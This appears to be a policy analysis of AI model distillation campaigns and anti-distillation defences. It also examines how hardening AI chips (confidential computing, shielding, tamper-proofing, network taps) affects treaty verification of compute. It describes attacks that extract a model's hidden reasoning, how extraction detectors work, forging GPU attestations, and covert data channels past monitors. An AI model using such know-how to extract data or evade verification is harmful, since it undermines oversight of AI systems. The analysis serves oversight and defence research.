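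Anthropic argued that governments should care because copied models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop weapons, and because distillation helps Chinese laboratories overcome US limits on exports of advanced chips. In April, a White House memo accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, the think tank CNAS (2026) called unauthorised distillation a strategic vulnerability.

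On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three laboratories Anthropic had named. The agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

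None of the three laboratories had publicly answered Anthropic's accusation when TechInformed reported on it, but Chinese officials have answered the US government several times. The embassy called the White House memo "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and the foreign ministry dismissed the September advisory as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson says that the accusations have no legal basis, that distillation is a neutral technique used worldwide, and that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models themselves. The ministry also promised countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies.

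The agencies, like the commerce ministry, call distillation legitimate and useful, so the two sides agree on more than their language suggests. The agencies object to the use of fraudulent accounts and resellers to get around regional restrictions and terms of use, and the ministry's statement doesn't address that charge.

### What the defences can do

The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious accounts and prompts, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and share information with one another. These measures and the companies' own may affect who can send queries, which query patterns raise an alarm, what the service returns, or what someone can trace later in a finished model.

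In October, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark of ten defences, none of which restricts who can send queries. They tested the defences by training a 7-billion-parameter model on a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to 1,000 queries.

| Defence | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Query detection (three methods) | Whether it distinguished a distiller's queries from ordinary ones | Two methods recognised one attack's machine-generated queries, but another attack's queries looked mostly ordinary |
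| Altered answers (three methods) | Whether the student became less capable or less like its teacher | One method had a modest and fairly consistent effect, while the other two depended on the attack |
| Hidden signals in answers (three methods) | Whether the student carried the signal after training | The signals did not survive consistently |
| Lineage test (one method) | Whether students resembled the teacher more than unrelated models did | It worked for one attack and failed for two others |

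A thousand queries is tiny compared with Anthropic's 16 million exchanges, so these results may not hold for a real campaign. The benchmark measures only the defences' effect on distillers. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much any of the defences hinders an uninvited auditor, meaning someone who tests a service through an ordinary account without the company's agreement. Researchers could measure this by serving an open model with and without a defence and running the published audits on both versions. Until someone does, most of the losses have to be inferred from how the audits and the defences work.

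### Who may send queries

Anthropic has strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because fraudsters used these routes most often. Academic auditors are likely to use the same routes. A university team can presumably pass an identity check, but only by telling the company who it is.

Auditors who don't identify themselves may still be recognisable. Anthropic used request metadata to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. A company could use the same kind of data to identify auditors among its customers and give them better answers than everyone else. There is no evidence that any company does this, but the possibility makes an ordinary account a less reliable check on what a company shows its official evaluators.

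Auditors probably lose less from action against resellers. The advisory describes a grey market of "transfer stations" that resell access to American models, and Anthropic found one such network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. These resellers resemble the shadow APIs that Zhang and colleagues audited, which often supplied a different model from the one advertised, so customers and researchers might be better off without them.

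### Which queries look suspicious

A single question from a distiller usually looks harmless, so detectors examine many at once. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare a batch of 1,500 queries with a company's past traffic. Software first converts each query into a vector, so that queries with similar meanings have similar vectors. The detector then calculates

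distance = similarity within the batch + similarity within past traffic − 2 × similarity between them

and raises an alarm if the distance is larger than past traffic would normally produce. Gao and colleagues used a formula of the same form to compare an endpoint's answers with those of the original model. An auditor can therefore use it to check a provider, and a provider can use it to check its customers.

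Suppose past queries have an average similarity of 0.2 to one another and 0.1 to an auditor's prompt. If the auditor sends that prompt 1,500 times, the similarity within the batch is 1, and the batch's distance from past queries is 1 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = 1. An ordinary batch would have a distance of 0.2 + 0.2 − 2 × 0.2 = 0. Many audits repeat prompts. Chauvin and colleagues' monitor sends the letter "x" every time, and the relay audit repeats five prompts.

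In tests, the detector raised a false alarm on 0.3% of ordinary batches and caught every batch that consisted entirely of extraction queries. The ordinary batches contained things like chat requests, news stories and film reviews, but no audits, so the 0.3% doesn't indicate how often the detector would flag an auditor. Like Kimpson's signature check on a GPU, the detector learns only from permitted activity, so an alarm may have an innocent cause.

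Query counts per account don't distinguish auditors from distillers very well either. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 700 exchanges each, while Bruckner's survey used 1,200 queries for most of its models. Anthropic relied more on signs of coordination, such as shared payment methods and tens of thousands of similar prompts from hundreds of accounts. One *API-TAIL* audit, with 200 requests, would probably go unnoticed, but a large safety evaluation is more likely to attract attention.

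The content of an evaluation can also look suspicious. OpenAI watches for users who score the model's responses, try to extract its reasoning or generate a lot of synthetic data, according to Semafor. *Adversarial Distillation* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) lists automated grading among the methods that distillers abuse, and notes that researchers increasingly use language models as graders. An evaluator who asks Claude to grade another model's answers against a list of criteria is doing something that DeepSeek's accounts also did.

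### Hidden reasoning and missing logprobs

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Companies often hide this text or show only a summary, because the full version is valuable to anyone trying to distil the model. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports Anthropic's finding that a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming test, compared with 71.8% for one that saw only summaries. Hiding the reasoning reduced the benefit of distillation, but the student could still do well.

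Distillers have therefore tried to make models repeat their hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one such campaign, which began by early July 2026. The people behind it manipulated the model through its normal interface, without breaking into OpenAI's systems. In November, OpenAI reported that in its internal tests such attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that the company's new methods have reduced the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. Anthropic can count only the distillation it recognises, so the real reduction may be smaller.

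O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an autonomous program is going wrong. An outside auditor might similarly want it to find out whether a model had inferred that it was being tested. But much of this text was already hidden, so auditors mainly lost access to it through a leak. O'Shei also accepts that a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how it reached its answer, which made the text imperfect evidence.

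The new limits on ordinary features may matter more. With some of the latest Claude models, API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit the record of a conversation. OpenAI's service discards the later reasoning if a customer changes an earlier message. These limits would make it harder for auditors to test a message's effect by changing it and keeping everything else the same, as they sometimes do.

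Anthropic also uses a classifier to block attempts to extract reasoning. It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests overall, but the rate could be much higher for a small group. If auditors made one request in 10,000, the classifier could block all of them and its error rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. A fingerprinting test probably wouldn't trigger the classifier, but a study of how a model reasons might. Since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for the requests it blocks. It acknowledges that this affects some legitimate users and that some developers have had to update their software.

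Withholding logprobs is harder to justify as a defence against distillation. All six attacks in the October benchmark used only text, so removing logprobs wouldn't stop distillation, though it might make it less efficient. Auditors would lose their cheapest way to track changes and have to rely on text-only tests.

### Answers altered in secret

The advisory's most controversial recommendation is that companies secretly give suspected distillers worse answers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists the changes, which include less thorough reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. Companies wouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the changes could work around them. According to Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026), the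 agencies want companies to do this only when they are highly confident that a request is malicious.

The advisory makes an exception for safety researchers and third-party evaluators, whom companies should tell about any changes. But a company can tell only the evaluators it knows about, so an uninvited auditor would have to give up its independence to benefit from the exception, or risk testing a model that other customers don't get.

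If a company did misclassify an auditor, a fingerprinting test might correctly detect that the answers had changed, but the auditor could wrongly conclude that the company had replaced the model. Worse, a safety evaluator who tested a version with reduced reasoning could report that the model was less capable, and so less dangerous, than it was. The error could be large. The resold versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash did far worse than the official service on medical questions, possibly because of reduced reasoning.

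Two organisations could run the same test at the same time and compare results. If the results differed, they would know the company was treating them differently, but might not know which of them had the normal version.

Anthropic had already tried a different kind of hidden safeguard. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it quietly downgraded certain requests. Fortune (2026) reports that the company had disclosed this in a 319-page safety document, and that AI researchers were angry when they noticed. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, and that using hidden ones let it target them more narrowly and release the model sooner. It called its choice "the wrong tradeoff", apologised, and promised to show users whenever a weaker model answered instead. Three months later, the agencies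 recommended hidden changes against distillers.

In the October benchmark, two of the three methods for altering answers worked against some attacks but had little effect on others, which gives companies some reason to hesitate before using such methods. Companies may have better ones, but they would need a substantial benefit to justify making every outside test less trustworthy.

### Looking for traces in a finished model

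Some defences put the developer in the verifier's position. It suspects that a rival trained on its model's answers and wants to check without relying on the rival's word. The developer can add a faint statistical pattern to every answer, in the hope that a model trained on those answers will reproduce it. A lineage test needs no such preparation. The developer asks both models the same questions and compares the answers, much as Bruckner did when he found that Writer's Palmyra X5 closely resembled Qwen3.

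A reliable test of either kind would help overseers as well as developers. Anyone could apply a lineage test to a released model without seeing the accuser's records. A regulator could use one to check a company's declarations about its training data. If distilled copies lose their safeguards, as Anthropic expects, it would also be useful to know which models are copies.

Existing tests do not reliably detect whether a student model was trained on a teacher's marked answers. In the benchmark, one pattern often left no detectable signal in the student. Another sometimes scored lower in students trained on marked answers than in students trained on unmarked ones, when it should have scored higher. This second signal weakened when attackers changed the answers before training on them, but their students also imitated the teacher less closely. A student trained on millions of marked answers might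 show a clearer signal than one trained on a thousand, but the benchmark did not test this.

Auditors would probably lose little if the company marked the answers it gave to all users, since they would only need to collect new reference answers once. The exception is an endpoint that serves an open model, because the marking could make its answers differ from those of the published weights even though the provider had changed nothing else.

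A hidden pattern also depends on the developer's secret key, so others can't confirm a match unless the developer shares the key. The trusted third party that Finlayson and colleagues suggested for their ellipse signature might work here too.

### When only the accuser has the logs

To show that a company's success depends on illicit distillation, an accuser must establish that certain accounts broke the rules, that the company controlled them, that it trained a model on the answers those accounts received, and that this training made the model much better. A service's logs are good evidence for the first two claims and weaker evidence for the others.

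Anthropic has published a fairly detailed description of its logs. It linked the accounts to the laboratories through internet addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and says other companies had seen some of the same behaviour. Some Moonshot metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its public product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Outsiders can read the product plans but can't see the traffic. Anthropic has good reasons not to publish the logs, because publishing them might expose other customers and would show distillers how it caught them.

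The logs don't show what a laboratory did with the answers. Besides training on them, it might use a rival's model to write software or to compare it with its own, and the advisory says that MiniMax did use Claude Code for internal software development. Still, millions of requests aimed at a few valuable abilities, some asking for step-by-step reasoning, suggest training. The laboratory's own training records would show whether it trained on the answers.

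The advisory adds the authority of three government agencies but gives outsiders little to check. SecureWorld points out that it offers no direct evidence that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns. The advisory also repeats the account of MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so at least part of it may rest on Anthropic's evidence rather than a separate investigation.

One claim in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in early 2025. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of V3, but the advisory's dates would still be wrong. The mistake is a good reason for someone else to examine the evidence,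 though it doesn't refute the broader accusation.

An independent examiner could inspect the logs of several companies in confidence and check whether they point to the same laboratories. Only the accused laboratories could fully answer whether they trained models on the outputs. The European Commission could ask any of them that offer general-purpose models in the EU.

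## Whether hardening chips also blinds verifiers

Hardware makers are closing leaks in their chips, much as AI companies are closing leaks in their services. A verifier who measures a chip could therefore lose access in the same way as an auditor who queries a model. This worry amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Verifiers learn what a chip is doing from the same signals that attackers read.
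2. Hardening the chip against attackers removes those signals.
3. Verifiers have no other way to learn what the chip is doing.

If all three are true, better security always means worse oversight, and governments have to choose between them. But hardening covers several different measures. Confidential computing encrypts and isolates a running job. Shielding and filtering stop signals from leaving a room or travelling along a cable. Tamper-proofing makes a device hard to open or alter without leaving traces. Data centres may also smooth their power use with batteries. Each measure affects verifiers differently, and the effect depends heavily on where the verifier puts its sensor.

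### How a GPU hides a job

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it, and whoever runs the computer can then read it. Confidential computing prevents this for customers who rent machines. NVIDIA introduced it for GPUs with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. It also requires an Intel or AMD processor that can run the customer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the machine's owner never receives.

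Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain the design on the company's behalf. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct much of it from outside, because NVIDIA has published few technical details. It works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each GPU.
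2. When the GPU starts, it runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
3. The GPU and the customer's virtual machine agree on a shared secret. They derive keys from it and use them to protect the data they exchange.
4. A firewall shuts the machine's owner out of the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers.
5. The GPU signs a report about itself, called an attestation. The report contains hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings, which are short codes that change if the firmware or settings change.
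6. Software in the virtual machine checks the signature against a chain of certificates that ends with NVIDIA, and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's list of correct values. If everything matches, the customer can start work.

The firewall hides most of the register values that an administrator could otherwise read. Gu, Valdez and colleagues read about 4.2 million register addresses on an H100, as an administrator might. In normal mode, about 333,000 (7.94%) returned a nonzero value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 (0.02%) did. NVIDIA also turns off the chip's performance counters, because an attacker could use them to infer what the chip is doing, and limits remote management to data about the card's health.

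Overseers lose some of these signals too. Rahman and Tajdari's training detector relies on nine readings from NVIDIA's software. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list which readings count as health data, so it is unclear how many of the nine a cloud company checking its customers would still receive. The customer's virtual machine could report the readings instead, but then the customer being checked would control the report. The argument that hardening chips blinds verifiers is probably right for a cloud company that relies on telemetry.

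A current probe should fare better, since NVIDIA's paper describes no measure to disguise the current a GPU draws. The GPU has to work on decrypted data, and the dip in current during each weight update should remain. But encrypting transfers may change the timing of the work, so a verifier would have to record a new reference with confidential mode switched on and retest its detector.

### What an attestation can tell a verifier

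Attestation gives verifiers another source of information, which weakens the third premise. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote user checks two reports, one from the GPU and one from the processor covering the virtual machine. If the virtual machine could run only an approved inference program, the two reports would be good evidence that nobody was using the chip for training.

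They would be weak evidence if the program could load new code or a new model after it started. The GPU's report covers firmware and settings but doesn't identify the model. Baker and colleagues say a related problem is unsolved, which is how to confirm what code a job runs, and where its model and data are, when the operator may be obscuring them. They still think security features in chips could reveal more about how a chip is used than any external device could, for instance by logging traces of its activity for confidential analysis.

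Confidential computing can also protect the check. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a provider divides its secret model into blocks of layers. For each request, it records the numbers that enter and leave every block, along with their hashes. The customer then selects a block, loads it into protected memory and repeats the calculation. If the provider used a different model or made up the answer, the results won't match the record. Without the protected memory, the customer could copy the model's weights, so a provider would be unlikely to allow the check.

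### When the operator owns the machine

NVIDIA's design aims to stop basic physical attacks, including ones that use a device attached to a server's memory connection. It doesn't try to stop sophisticated physical attacks or attacks that only interrupt the service.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built such a device for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They used it on a machine with a fully trusted, up-to-date status to obtain a key that an Intel processor uses to prove that it can be trusted. They could then present another computer's GPU attestation as their own and pass NVIDIA's check while running work without any protection. They also extracted secret keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of AMD's newest processors.

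The weakness was in the processors, which the GPU's protection depends on. Intel's announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) classes the attack of the same name as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. NVIDIA therefore promises protection against a kind of attack that Intel and AMD, whose processors it relies on, have excluded.

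A cloud customer may be able to tolerate this, because the cloud company guards its own building and has a reputation to protect. A treaty verifier is in a worse position, because the operator it is checking owns the building and can spend as long as it likes with the machines. An attestation from an unguarded machine shows that the operator has a valid key, but it is weak evidence of what the machine is doing. Chuang and colleagues report that some services have begun checking whether machines are in secure locations, or plan to accept only listed processors. Either way, a verifier would need someone it trusts to guard the machines.

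A verifier who relies on attestations needs hardened chips and is not blinded by them. When a chip's protection fails, attackers benefit, and so does an operator who wants to deceive the verifier with a false attestation.

The verifier also needs to trust NVIDIA, which issues the certificates, runs the service that reports whether any have been revoked, and supplies the list of correct values. A European regulator might accept that, but Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre would be relying on an American company to vouch for its own country's compliance.

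### Shields, filters and batteries

A metal enclosure weakens radio emissions before they leave the room. The ModelSpy attack recovered a network's architecture from several metres away, and a good enclosure should prevent that, but it doesn't affect a current probe on a cable inside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's survey *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests that a verifier could place its own sensors inside the shielding, close to the source of a signal. An inspector with permission to enter could then still read the signal, but a spy across the street could not, and neither could an intelligence agency trying to check a rival without permission.

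Filters on power cables let the mains current through and block faster variations. A probe between the filter and the chip still records both, and a probe beyond the filter might also pick up something useful. According to MIRI, a filter has to pass frequencies up to at least ten times that of the mains to avoid wasting power, which means about 600 hertz where the mains runs at 60. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the phases of training differed most below 200 hertz, which such a filter would let through. But they measured the current at the GPU, and the server's power supply may even it out before it reaches the filter, so someone would have to test whether a probe beyond the filter can detect those differences.

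There is less evidence about power smoothing. Batteries could hide training's regular power swings from a meter on the grid side, but the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* don't show how much a real battery would reduce them.

Batteries should interfere less with estimates of how much computing took place, because they change when a building draws energy from the grid but have little effect on how much it draws over a week. Their energy losses would add some uncertainty to the overhead, and so to β, the share of a chip's capacity that a power reading can't account for.

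### Sealing the chip or the sensor

Tamper-proofing the operator's servers can keep out verifiers as well as spies. The verifier would have to fit any probe inside a server before the operator seals it. After that, the verifier could still measure the cables outside. Tamper-proofing the verifier's sensor helps the verifier, because it prevents the operator from secretly changing the readings. But the operator will want to look inside the sensor, in case it records more than the two sides agreed.

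MIRI suggests setting the verifier's electronics in clear resin mixed with reflective particles. Inspectors record the particle pattern and can later check whether it has changed. This check can reveal tampering that happens after the resin has set, but not a fault that someone built into the electronics earlier. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya considers seals a useful extra but doubts that they will reliably expose tampering by a highly capable state soon. His design therefore also requires physical monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers still have to develop.

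Inspectors can also open a random sample of devices. If a share *p* of the devices contains a forbidden change, and inspectors always notice it, the chance that *n* inspections find at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 1% of devices are altered, inspecting 300 gives a 95% chance of finding an altered one. More destructive inspections find better-hidden changes but are expensive. MIRI estimates that taking apart ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars. If 1% of racks were altered, ten inspections would have less than a 10% chance of finding one, and if 10% were altered, the chance would still be only 65%. Destroying a few racks might discourage an operator from altering many of them, but it wouldn't reliably detect changes to only a few.

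### Network taps and the routes around them

A network tap reads or fingerprints the ordinary traffic on a data link, so it doesn't need the chip to leak anything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every link between an AI cluster and the outside world. A gateway device would hash the traffic and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator kept the traffic itself.

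The verifier could later choose hashes at random and require the operator to bring the matching data to a secure facility. The facility would rerun the computation and check that it produced the recorded result. If the operator had misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one misreported record.

The design tries to protect each side from the other's electronics. A glass splitter copies the light that carries the hashes, so the operator can see exactly what the verifier receives and recalculate the hashes to make sure they contain nothing else. The gateway also changes the timing of the traffic and rewrites parts of it that an operator could use to hide messages. It does this with random numbers that both sides help generate, so neither can choose them.

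But a tap can't record results that leave by another route. Cankaya and colleagues leave the physical monitoring of the building to others, and they don't claim that their gateway prevents secret work inside it. MIRI's survey considers how a verifier might block the other routes, which it could otherwise leave open as covert channels. It starts from a theorem that limits how fast anyone can send information over any channel:

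*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

Here *C* is the number of bits per second, *B* is the range of available frequencies in hertz, and *S*/*N* is the ratio of signal power to noise power. If *B* is a billion hertz and the signal is as strong as the noise, the limit is a billion bits a second. If the signal is 1.4 million times weaker than the noise, the limit is about 1,000. The verifier can reduce *S* with shields and filters, and with sensors that force the operator to keep any hidden signal faint. It can also increase *N* by adding noise.

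MIRI would tolerate data transfers of a few thousand bits a second. At 5,000 bits a second, an operator would need more than three years to move the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter. Similarly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has considered an arms treaty verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

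MIRI also assumes that the operator will cheat only if the risk of detection is low, so several imperfect defences together may be enough to deter it. The survey estimates that materials for one group of eight racks would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, less than 1% of the price of the racks. That excludes guards and inspections, and the survey is based on three weeks of research. MIRI expects that governments would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting such a design.

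### Where the two designs conflict

An analogue sensor, such as a current probe, works only if the chip's activity produces a measurable signal, while a tap works only if every other signal is too weak to carry useful information out. An enclosure can meet both requirements if the signal is strong at a probe inside it and faint outside. The verifier can then take its measurement, and the operator can't use the same emissions to send data to an accomplice.

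Some conflicts between hardening and verification remain. MIRI proposes adding noise to power cables at the frequencies that filters let through, up to several thousand hertz. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe gets almost all its information from below 20,000 hertz, so the noise could hide its signal. The verifier could subtract the noise, since it would know what it had added, or put the probe closer to the chip. Neither study tested the noise and the probe together.

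The probe's recordings also have to be processed somewhere. Cankaya proposes that sensors inside a data centre send the verifier only an alarm. His sensors only look for signals that shouldn't be there, while a current probe needs software to interpret its readings. Under the same rule, that software would have to run on site, and both sides would have to be satisfied that it worked properly.

Confidential computing creates a different problem for the taps Baker and colleagues describe, which intercept data travelling between AI chips. On Hopper systems with eight GPUs, the fast links between the GPUs remained unencrypted even in confidential mode. NVIDIA encrypts these links on the newer Blackwell generation, so a tap on them would collect data that verifiers couldn't read. This is the best example of hardening that removes a signal verifiers had planned to use.

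For encrypted links elsewhere in a data centre, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues suggest that the operator store the keys and provide them when the secure facility checks the traffic. That may not work for links between GPUs, because NVIDIA's confidential mode uses temporary keys and destroys them when the virtual machine shuts down. NVIDIA would probably have to offer a version of this mode that keeps the keys for a later inspection.

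### The missile precedent

Arms negotiators faced a similar choice in the Cold War. During a test flight, a missile transmits measurements of its performance, known as telemetry, to engineers on the ground. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's telemetry, which helped them check compliance with limits on missiles. Encrypting it would have protected military secrets, but it could also have hidden violations.

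The SALT II treaty, signed in June 1979, allowed each side to encrypt its telemetry, but neither could deliberately deny the other information, by encryption or other means, "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance". The treaty also banned deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites and similar equipment, including missile-silo shelters that impeded verification. It didn't require either side to change its existing construction practices.

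SALT II did not settle who would decide whether encryption had impeded verification. When Ronald Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986, he cited Soviet encryption of telemetry as one of the violations, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

START I, signed in 1991, had stricter rules. Its protocol required the two sides to exchange telemetry, although the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes the rules as a ban on encrypting and exchanging it. After each test, the side that launched the missile had 65 days to hand over tapes of all the telemetry it had broadcast. Each side also had a limited right not to broadcast some data. The later New START treaty was narrower. Its telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, applied duties such as announcing radio frequencies only to launches that a side intended to consider for an exchange.

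In these treaties, rival governments restricted a useful defence to allow verification. An AI agreement could similarly let operators encrypt and shield their chips as long as an agreed sensor still received its signal. START I is the better model because it specified what each side had to provide and left less room for argument about intentions.

The comparison has limits. A country that stopped collecting missile telemetry would have learned less from its own tests, whereas operators have no use for their chips' stray emissions and lose little by suppressing them. SALT II verification also relied on equipment outside the monitored country's territory. A current probe has to be inside the data centre, so a promise not to interfere with verification would be useless without permission to install the probe.

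Encryption also hid the measurements that missile verifiers wanted to read, whereas a current probe doesn't read the data on the chip. Banning encryption on chips would therefore expose customers' data without improving the probe's signal. A government could also give up encryption far more easily on occasional missile tests than on AI chips, which may run all day for customers whose data, such as hospital records, is protected by privacy law.

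### Which hardware to trust

Researchers who design verification systems disagree mainly about which hardware each side should have to trust. Baker and colleagues think checks built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and some of the necessary features are already common because they also protect against hackers. But the verifier has to trust the supplier, and operators might have to replace insecure chips. NVIDIA's current design is also hard for outsiders to assess. Gu, Valdez and colleagues couldn't determine whether one of the six routes data take to the GPU was secure, because its software is closed, and they asked NVIDIA to explain why the remaining registers have to stay visible.

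External taps and sensors can work with chips that operators already own, and they let a verifier begin with equipment much simpler than a GPU. Baker and colleagues propose devices that both sides have examined, and expect that analysing the recordings will require secure clusters. Engineers would have to build and install the devices and clusters, and some of the strongest taps would require changes to the hardware around the chips.

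Cankaya goes further and recommends that researchers largely give up on making complex chips that two rival states can both trust. He cites an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by altering the chemical treatment of its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. He also notes that three decades of work on jointly trusted electronics for nuclear inspections succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

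His alternative would give the operator, the verifier and a third party separate computers from different suppliers, in a sealed room at the data centre. All three check the same sample of the operator's records, and a result leaves the room only if they agree. Both sides have to inspect only simple parts, such as glass splitters, one-way links and enclosures.

For rivals like the United States and China, this is a more convincing starting point than asking one side to trust the other's chips. A national regulator supervising companies might not need it, since it may be willing to trust a chip maker outside the dispute. The design also shifts much of the difficulty to the sealed room, where the verifier's own computer handles model weights and customer data. A leak of a few thousand bits a second from the operator's cluster might be tolerable, but Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits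 could matter in the sealed room. If the computers disagree, the cause could be a malfunction or cheating, and he leaves the procedure for determining which to future work.

These approaches can also support each other. Attestations from guarded machines could narrow what a probe has to detect, and a probe could expose work that a false attestation concealed.

### What each kind of hardening leaves visible

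The blinding argument applies most strongly to observers who have no right to enter a data centre and to anyone who relies on the chip's own counters. It is much weaker for sensors that the two sides have agreed to install. Most of the entries below are inferences from how the defences work, because verification tools have rarely been tested on hardened systems.

| Hardening | Where a verifier can probably still measure | Where it may lose the signal |
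|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | On the GPU's power cable, or on links at the edge of the cluster if the operator keeps the keys | In counters read by the cloud company, and on encrypted links between GPUs |
| Shielding and filtering | Inside the enclosure, or between the filter and the chip | Outside the building, and possibly beyond the filter |
| Tamper-proofing | On cables outside the seal, or inside if the verifier installs the sensor first | Inside a device that the operator has already sealed |
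| Power smoothing | Between the batteries and the chips | On the grid side of the batteries, for a detector that looks for a rhythm |

An agreement that regulates only encryption would therefore leave out much of what a verifier needs. An agreement would also have to specify where the sensors go, who guards them, and whether the operator may later add a filter or battery between a sensor and the chips.
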